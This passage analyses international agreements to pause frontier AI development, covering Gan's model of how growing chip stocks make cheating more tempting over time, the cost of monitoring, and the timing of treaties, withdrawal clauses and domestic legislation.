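Even a sensible order can fail if it takes too long. In Gan's model, two countries agree to stop improving their AI systems but keep buying chips, so each one's computing power doubles every six months. This makes cheating more dangerous the longer the pause lasts. If the trailing country secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, but if it resumed after two years, it would need only 5.7 months.

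The leader has to discover the cheating and respond before the follower catches up. The less time it has, the more the countries must spend on monitoring to deter cheating, and at some point the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In Gan's example, this happens when the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, almost 19 months into the pause.

| Assumption | How long the agreement stays worthwhile |
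|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It is never worthwhile |

Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months. Gan's exact figures mean little, because they rest on assumptions about what each country gains and what monitoring costs. But the basic problem would arise in any pause that let countries keep adding chips. An agreement that also limited chip purchases should last longer.

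A domestic-first plan that begins with a strict limit could leave little time to negotiate. If American developers stopped and China caught up in 12 months, the United States would have about a year to reach an agreement. The Montreal Protocol came nine years after the American ban on CFC sprays, and an international bribery convention came twenty years after the American law against foreign bribery. A mild law, or one that takes effect only once China acts, avoids this deadline.

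Treaty-first plans have a timing problem too. The United States passed its chemical weapons law 18 months after the treaty bound it. If an AI pause treaty met the same delay, nearly all of Gan's 18.9 months would pass before officials had the power to inspect American developers.

Governments will also want to know how they can leave an agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at major arms control and environmental treaties and found that none set out specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends limits for a fixed period and a new organisation that would then specify when countries could safely develop AI again. Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started building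 one, members could leave in time to stay ahead.

Domestic law would have to change just as quickly. Suppose Congress wrote a training limit into a statute and China then gave four months' notice of withdrawal. American companies would have to obey the limit until Congress repealed it, which could easily take more than four months. Legislators who foresaw this might refuse to pass the limit. They could instead let the regulator lift it on the day the agreement ended, but China would then know how quickly American companies could start again, and might insist on a longer notice period.
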